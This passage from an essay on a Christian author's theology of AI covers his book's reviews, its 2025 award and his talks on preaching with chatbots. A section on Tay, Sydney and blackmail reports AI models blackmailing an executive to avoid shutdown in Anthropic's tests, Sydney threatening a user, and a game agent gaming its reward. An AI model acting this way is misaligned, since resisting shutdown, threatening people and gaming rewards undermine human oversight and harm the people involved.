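Lowe judged this the book's strongest chapter, though he wanted a fuller theology of tools. Sherlock found it useful on AI's dangers but objected to the doctrine behind it. He accepted that people generally "have sinned" but thought that calling everyone "sinful" went too far. The surveillance argument holds even if he is right, because it requires only a few bad rulers.

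### Identity and ability

Driscoll thinks AI has arrived at a bad time for human self-respect. In the past, a man named Baker knew his God, his country and his trade, because his father and great-grandfather had been bakers. People now have to work out who they are, and most settle on what they can do. In *What if the rise of AI is exposing a crisis*, a 2026 Gospel Coalition interview with Christopher Watkin, Driscoll predicted that AI would overtake people in intelligence, creativity and economic usefulness, the qualities on which they base their self-respect.

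His answer is the image of God, the teaching from Genesis 1 that God made people to resemble and represent him. People receive this as a gift before they have done anything. When Watkin asked whether AI might be better at ruling the earth, the task God gives people in the same passage, Driscoll replied that God never chose people for being the best candidates. God also chose Israel over Rome and Persia, and Nazareth over grander places. On this view, a newborn or a severely disabled adult has full worth, whatever a machine can do.

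Michael Collie named this as the first of three ways the book had helped him. He compared defining people by what machines cannot yet do to the "god of the gaps", a God whom believers use to explain whatever science has not, and whose role shrinks as science explains more. The comparison is good, but Collie directs SparkLit, which gave the book its 2025 award, so he is not a disinterested reviewer. He states his position under the review. His closing lines also nearly repeat the citation in SparkLit's *2025 Australian Christian Literature Awards* (2025), so the two count as one opinion.

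Sherlock doubted that identity is really the focus of Western culture. He also thought Driscoll read Genesis selectively, contrasting people with animals but ignoring that God made both on the sixth day. The Genesis objection does little to weaken the main claim, since people can be made on the same day as animals and still bear God's image.

The harder question is whether a machine could ever be a person. Driscoll distrusts sentences that begin "AI will never do", because AI keeps doing what they rule out, but he accepts ones that begin "AI will never be". In Genesis 2, God forms the man from dust and breathes life into him, and Driscoll thinks AI is only very cleverly arranged dust, with no inner experience. But if personhood is God's gift and does not depend on ability, nobody can rule out a machine being a person on the grounds that it runs on matrix algebra. Watkin remarked that it was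 up to God whether AI was ever more than dirt. Driscoll's view of human worth does not depend on his being right about machines.

He is also unfair to the Australian philosopher Peter Singer, his example of the opposite view. Driscoll suggested that if worth depends on competence, a superior AI might matter far more than people do. But for Singer, a being that cannot feel anything has no interests to consider, so a brilliant machine that felt nothing would not matter morally. Singer does tie the wrongness of killing partly to self-awareness, and Driscoll has good reason to oppose that.

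### Empathy and hammers

Driscoll gives practical advice on work, which Collie sums up as "Become a plumber." In a passage that Collie quotes from page 179, Driscoll says that intellectual and creative jobs are under the most direct threat and that the safest are the "most relational or most physical".

Goldman Sachs figures reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) partly support this. Companies had blamed AI for 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026. Goldman saw weaker employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs, while construction jobs linked to data centres were 319,000 above their normal trend since 2022.

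The construction figure is weaker support than it looks. Those builders have work because companies want data centres, which doesn't show that AI can't do construction, and the work ends when the buildings are finished. Customer service is also a problem for his argument, since it consists of dealing with people. He could reply that reading out a refund policy takes less empathy than nursing, but then "relational" covers fewer jobs than it first seems to. The layoff count also leaves out companies that stop hiring. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Goldman's October projection that AI could displace one worker in 11, with the layoffs probably not coming until a recession.

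Driscoll himself has become less sure about the hammer. He told Watkin his biggest concern was that AI would do to people what the car did to horses, whose numbers in America fell by about 80 per cent. He also said robotics would extend this to the physical trades. He did not think a life of leisure would make up for the loss of work, because he believes people are made to worship God as they work, as Adam did before the fall.

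### The unbundled life

Driscoll applies the marketing term "unbundling" to relationships. Just as a viewer might want to buy English football without the rest of the pay-TV package, a person might want a child without a spouse, or an online sermon without the congregation. Driscoll had read about a Reddit user who said that asking a chatbot for advice was like talking to their mum. He observed that such a person has separated the advice from the mother and may stop ringing her. He told Steele that unbundling is not always wrong, but that each decision to opt out weakens a community that depends on people turning up.

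Driscoll argues that AI makes the temptation stronger because it can fit everything to one person. He grants that the result may look like heaven, since a visitor from 1850 would be amazed at the food, clothes and entertainment in an ordinary Australian house. But he compares it to candy, which never turns into vegetables however much it improves. He describes the new creation as a community in which people give things up for one another. Church is practice for it, because people there listen to announcements meant for somebody else and sing songs that are not their favourites.

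His evidence is mainly about television. In the book's first chapter he cites the political scientist Robert Putnam, who reported that active involvement in American community organisations fell by 45 per cent between 1985 and 1994. With Orr he described a 50 per cent fall in civic engagement generally, including voting, churchgoing and dinner with the neighbours, a much larger claim. Putnam blamed television, but gave more weight to the dying out of an unusually civic generation. The case that AI will do the same as television is plausible, but so far rests mostly on analogy.

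Lowe complained that technology fades into the background in the last two themes. The complaint is weaker here than for the chapter on the cross, because a chatbot that replaces a phone call to one's mother is a specific effect of AI, and Collie considered the harm to relationships the book's main warning. Sherlock wanted more on Jesus' own teaching about the kingdom of God and on the hope of a new heaven and earth, which is a fair request of a chapter about the new creation.

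### Is the book built on fear?

Sherlock's most serious criticism, which applies to the whole book, is that Driscoll sees the world through "oppositional" eyes, as if Western Christians lived in a bubble and all was lost outside it. Sherlock did not recognise his own non-churchgoing friends in the book's unbelievers, and he was reluctant to recommend it to Christians who are not thoroughly confident in their faith.

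The first chapter does not fit that description well. Driscoll tells Christian readers "don't be afraid" and treats technology as God's gift, including the farmer's methods in Isaiah 28. He gives the Bible the final word but says he does not want it to exclude reason or experience. McAlpine concluded that Christians need not fear or venerate new technology, and Collie found the book "above all, reassuring".

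But Sherlock objects mainly to the four chapters that follow, and he quotes them in support. On page 127 Driscoll writes that "grace is the opposite of nature", which is hard to reconcile with the farmer whom God instructs. On page 120 he calls evil "infinite". In his moral argument in the interviews, Driscoll likewise puts little trust in what unbelievers think about right and wrong. He is much warmer about what people make than about what they believe, which probably explains why Sherlock and McAlpine read the same book so differently.

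Sherlock overstates his case when he says the book offers churches nothing. He lists its practical tips himself, including one about looking for positive uses of AI in church activities, and says he is glad to endorse them. He is more convincing when he says it offers little to governments or businesses, though Driscoll was not writing for them.

Driscoll does not appear to have answered Sherlock or Lowe publicly. He did not mention any of his reviewers in his interview with Watkin.

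## The 2025 award and his later writing and speaking

*Made in Our Image* won the Australian Christian Book of the Year award in Melbourne on Thursday 21 August 2025, according to SparkLit's *2025 Australian Christian Book of the Year* (2025). SparkLit, the Society for Promoting Christian Knowledge Australia, runs the award. It also supports Christian writers and publishers, and supplies theological books to students and pastors in Asia, Africa and the Middle East. The National Council of Churches in Australia dates the ceremony to "Thursday, 24 August", but 24 August 2025 was a Sunday, and the Anglican Church League posted the result on 23 August.

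The award is worth $3,000, and only Australian citizens who normally live in the country can win it. Judges consider a book's originality, its style and suitability for its readers, the author's competence in the subject, the design, and whether the book meets a need for Christian writing in Australia. Publishers and authors entered 54 titles in 2025, including one by the former prime minister Scott Morrison.

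The other nine books on the shortlist were Robert S. Smith's *The Body God Gives*, on transgender theory; Mandy Smith's *Confessions of an Amateur Saint*; *Godaku Tjukurpa*, in which Pitjantjatjara artists illustrate 59 Bible verses; Andrew Judd's *Modern Genre Theory*; Mark Glanville's *Preaching in a New Key*; Sarah Irving-Stonebraker's *Priests of History*; Michael Jensen's *Subjects and Citizens*, also from Matthias Media; Matthew Pullar's poems, *This Teeming Mess of Glory*; and Graham Joseph Hill's *World Christianity*.

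The three judges were Greg Clarke, who runs Leprosy Mission Australia, has a doctorate in modern literature and won the award in 2014; Miriam Wei Wei Lo, a poet who has taught creative writing at university; and Catherine Place, a former schoolteacher who tutored at a Catholic seminary. They called the book a "realistic and fearless" assessment and praised its wit, balance and expert explanation of the technology. They also liked its claim that people have a place in the world that technology does not determine. None of the judges' biographies mentions computing, so their praise is better evidence that Driscoll's explanation of AI is clear than that it is correct.

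### Chatbots and total depravity

In December 2025 Driscoll published two articles on AI and sin a week apart. The second, *AI and the doctrine of sin* (Driscoll, 2025), appeared in The Melbourne Anglican on 12 December. It began as a talk he gave before the award, at the 2024 COSAC, a conference on science and Christianity whose theme that year was "Humanity 2.0?". ISCAST – Christianity and Science in Conversation organised the conference, and its journal later published Charles Sherlock's critical review of the book.

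The article opens with the claim that technology multiplies sin, and adds that AI-made misinformation will deepen political divisions. Its newer material is about the nature of large language models, which Driscoll describes as a "billion-dollar test" of total depravity. In Reformed theology, this doctrine means that sin has damaged every part of a person, including reason, desire and will, so that nobody can turn to God unaided, though not that people are as bad as they could be. Driscoll points out that developers had no collection of consistently holy or loving speech to train on, so they used the internet, which he thinks Paul's list of the "works of the flesh" in Galatians 5 describes fairly well. Early chatbots accordingly turned out racist, manipulative and abusive.

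This is a weak test of total depravity. Abusive chatbots show that many people write abuse online, which hardly anyone doubts, but the doctrine is about everyone, including people who are always polite online. The same training also taught chatbots to write kindly to the bereaved, and Driscoll does not say what result would have counted against the doctrine.

Driscoll had already complained that training by human raters turns chatbots into people-pleasers, and here he compares them to the Pharisees, the outwardly strict religious group whom Jesus criticised. As evidence, he describes giving a chatbot an evangelistic talk on sin and the cross and asking for a summary, which mentioned neither. He concluded that the program had understood the talk but chose to say what users prefer to hear.

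He may be right, since raters who dislike hearing about sin would push a model toward softening the subject. But this was one summary from a program he doesn't name. He could have asked the program what the talk taught about sin, to see whether it could report that accurately. He could then have given it a talk on another unwelcome subject, such as debt, to see whether it softened that too.

Driscoll also expects "constitutional" training, which gives a model written principles, to falter because sinful minds write the principles. But sinful parents manage to raise honest children, and sinful people also developed the training that cut blackmail in Anthropic's tests to about 3 per cent. The model did not become righteous, but it is a good deal safer because it blackmails far less often.

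### Tay, Sydney and blackmail

The first article appeared in the British magazine Premier Christianity on 5 December, under the headline "From racism to blackmail, AI is learning from humanity's sin - and copying it". Driscoll (2025) pairs Yann LeCun's prediction about destructive emotions with a similar one from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that there was no reason to expect a generic AI to have motives like love, hate or pride, because recreating them would take deliberate and expensive effort. Driscoll has a fair point about the expense, since chatbots picked up spiteful talk from ordinary text.

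His examples support him to different degrees. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it after about 16 hours, by which time it was posting Nazi slogans. Peter Lee, the Microsoft executive who apologised, blamed a coordinated attack by users who had found a weakness in it. Tay posted some of the worst messages because users told it to repeat them. Tay did copy human sin, but much of what it copied was the malice of a small group who set out to break it.

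Sydney was the internal name of the Bing chatbot that Microsoft launched in February 2023. The magazine calls it Tay's successor, though Microsoft had run another chatbot, Zo, in between. Sydney told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, to leave his wife, and it threatened a student who had published its instructions. Microsoft said that very long conversations could confuse the model and that it tended to match the tone of the person typing. Driscoll's explanation works best here, because the human writing used to train a model includes many examples of jealous lovers. Microsoft's account mainly explains why the behavior appeared when it did.

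The best-known cases of AI blackmail come from experiments. In 2025 Anthropic gave models control of a fictional company's email, let them discover that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair, and left them few other ways to prevent the shutdown. Models from several developers threatened to reveal the affair. They could have learned blackmail from novels and news reports, but a system with a goal also has a reason to avoid being switched off, whatever it has read. Driscoll's own story of a machine that clears people off the land to grow food relies on that kind of reasoning rather than on human vice.

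Programs that aren't trained on human text can go wrong too. In 2016 OpenAI trained one to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. It learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. The designers had rewarded the wrong thing. So human text explains a lot of what chatbots say, but less of why a capable system might do harm in pursuit of a goal.

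On 15 January 2026 Driscoll discussed a case where the sin was plainly the user's. People were asking Grok, Elon Musk's AI product, to sexualise ordinary photographs of real people, most often by putting them in bikinis. Driscoll (2026) called this a near-divine power and argued that how people feel about such powers depends on their view of human nature. The example is stronger than Tay because it had real victims and does not depend on a theory about what goes on inside the machine. Much also depends on the company, which can refuse the request however sinful the person making it.

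### What preachers lose

Driscoll had meanwhile returned to Dominic Steele's podcast to talk about sermons. The interview was out by 3 December 2025, when the Anglican Church League drew attention to it in *Ethics with AI and Preaching* (2025). Steele had seen a Facebook advertisement that offered to save preachers four to five hours a week. Driscoll replied, in The Pastor's Heart's *AI Ethics and Preaching*, that preachers spend those hours thinking as well as writing. He cited "Writing as Thinking", a 2008 article in the *Review of General Psychology*, which argued that people work out what they mean by writing it down. A preacher who saved five hours a week, forty weeks a year, would lose 6,000 hours of wrestling with the Bible over thirty years.

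He worries most about young ministers, who may automate the work before they have learned to do it. He recalled that in his first year at theological college, the staff discouraged students from buying Bible software that would identify Greek tenses for them. He also distinguished between knowing something and knowing where to find it. His grandmother knew her friends' phone numbers by heart, but he knows nobody's because his phone stores them. He thinks that is fine for phone numbers, but in Deuteronomy 6 God tells Israel to keep his words in their hearts as well as on their doorposts. In Driscoll's view, a pastor who has to ask a program about Genesis can look up God's words but does not keep them in the heart.

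A preacher who uses ChatGPT can also lose his own voice. Driscoll believes almost any congregation would prefer a sermon its pastor wrote to a ChatGPT sermon that was 5 per cent slicker. ChatGPT can also make errors. When Steele asked it about his guest, it wrongly described Driscoll as a lecturer at Moore College. Driscoll called this a plausible bluff, since he had studied there.

Other clergy disagree about how much of this work is worth keeping. In a report carried by WYSU (2025), the theologian Brad East said that for him "the drudgery is part of the point". Some ministers answered that AI draws on more sources than any person could and frees them to sit with the dying. The pastor Paul Hoffman asked whether an algorithm knows about the miscarriage or the divorce in a congregation. Driscoll's view of study is close to East's, but he also told Steele that an hour saved could allow another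 hospital visit.

### The uses he accepts

Driscoll uses AI in his own sermon preparation. His rule is to "chew first". He makes notes on each verse, reads the commentaries and forms a view, and only then asks ChatGPT for the best arguments against it. He likens the program to someone at the back of the room who is very knowledgeable, a little crazy and a little naive. He also finds it a good critic when he asks what is unclear or where he could cut 200 words. He ignores suggestions that would turn a talk into an essay by removing repetition or shrinking a story to a sentence. He avoids the fastest setting for difficult questions because he thinks it makes the most mistakes.

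Driscoll's test is that AI has taken over if the preacher could not have given the sermon without it. The test is useful but a little too strict. A preacher who learns from a commentary that he has misread a Greek verb could not have given the corrected sermon without the commentary, but nobody thinks the commentator wrote the sermon.

Driscoll judges plagiarism by asking how proportionate, purposeful and personal the borrowing was. He admitted that two of those three words had come from ChatGPT. In his view, copying a sentence matters less than copying a page, an honest mistake less than a deliberate theft, and borrowing a note on Hebrew grammar less than borrowing a story about the preacher's children.

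This advice is fuller than what he gave in 2024, and stricter in one respect. Speaking to Peter Orr on the Centre for Christian Living podcast that July, he recommended AI for Bible translation, including between simple and advanced English, and for suggesting opening questions for a Bible study. He compared it to a keen 19-year-old who won't admit when he doesn't know something, and told listeners to keep checking its output and to be honest about which words were theirs. By late 2025 he agreed with Steele that AI should not be the "idea generator". The two positions can be compatible if the preacher has studied the passage first, though borrowing two headings from ChatGPT suggests that the limit is hard to observe.

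### The conversation with Watkin

Driscoll discussed the subject further in 2026 with Christopher Watkin, who teaches at Monash University and hosts *Silicon Spiritualities*, a Gospel Coalition podcast about being human in the age of AI. To support his case about writing, Driscoll cited the MIT Media Lab's *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, which found that people who used ChatGPT for an essay remembered much less of what they had written. The study supports his advice to do the thinking before opening the program, but its 54 participants wrote short essays, so it provides little evidence about a lifetime of writing sermons.

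He also distinguished efficiency, which he likes, from narrow efficiency. In his view, a preacher who cares only about producing the sermon with the best reaction misses the training and growth in character that come from preparing it, and his ministry will eventually suffer. When a man once told Driscoll he was against efficiency, Driscoll asked whether he used a printer, and the man said he did. Driscoll thought the man objected only to the newest technology and no longer noticed the older technology he used.

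Driscoll's most original worry in the conversation is about hidden editing. He described a chatbot that had removed sin and the cross from one of his sermons and replaced them with therapeutic language, probably the same episode as in the Melbourne article. That edit was clumsy and easy to catch. He now fears changes of 1 or 2 per cent, made across hundreds of Bible studies at once, that shift the emphasis slightly from guilt before God to brokenness.

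Small changes of this kind would matter if they all went in the same direction, but it is not clear that they do. In February 2026 John Stevens discussed in Premier Christianity a study that had found AI biased towards American evangelical theology, which is nearly the opposite problem. Driscoll had told Steele that ChatGPT's memory function now stored the fact that he was an evangelical, and that it gave him better advice as a result. A program that adapts to each user might repeat that user's own opinions, whether evangelical or liberal. That would fit Driscoll's complaint about people-pleasing better than a single worldwide drift does.

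Earlier in the conversation, Watkin had raised the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its user a lifetime of simulated happiness. Nozick thought most people would refuse it because they want a real life. Driscoll answered that people are already inside one. He cited Romans 1, where Paul accuses people of suppressing the truth about God, and described young people who "marinate", lying in bed with a cup of tea and scrolling through videos for three or four hours. The comparison is loose, since anyone can put down a phone and Nozick asked about plugging in for life. But it raises doubt about Nozick's prediction, because people who would refuse a lifetime in the machine might accept it an evening at a time.

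### Talks in 2026 and changes of emphasis

His audiences have widened since the award. On 6 May 2026 he spoke at a breakfast session on faith and work, advertised for Christian workers in seven cities and online (City Bible Forum, 2026). ISCAST's *Gospel Wisdom for an AI World* (2026) announced an evening with Watkin at Ridley College in Melbourne on 19 June, co-sponsored by SparkLit, at which Driscoll was to speak on Genesis and the image of God. On 7 August he gave the annual public lecture at a church in Toowoomba, Queensland, titled "The Bible in the Age of AI" (St Bart's, 2026). He has also reached American listeners through Stand to Reason, an apologetics organisation, and spoken at his own university on "Will AI fix the world?" (TryBooking).

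Driscoll has talked less about extinction in his later interviews. In May 2024 The Pastor's Heart introduced his views with talk of a tsunami and a possible existential threat, and he explained the danger at length to both Steele and Orr that year. With Watkin he said his biggest concern was AI replacing human workers, and he mentioned *Terminator 2* only as a joke. This does not show that he changed his mind, because Steele's later interview was about preaching, Watkin's series is about human identity, and neither host asked him whether AI might kill everyone.

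His view of AI's usefulness has changed more clearly. He told Watkin that between 2023 and 2025 people laughed about the latest thing ChatGPT had said, but that by 2026 they had stopped laughing. Churches had therefore moved from theoretical questions to practical ones, such as whether a young minister may use an AI-written Bible study.

His theology has changed little. He still works through creation, sin, the cross and the new creation, and starts from the image of God when asked what people are worth. He also still thinks that AI feels nothing and never will, though he conceded that someone might tell him in 20 years that he was wrong.
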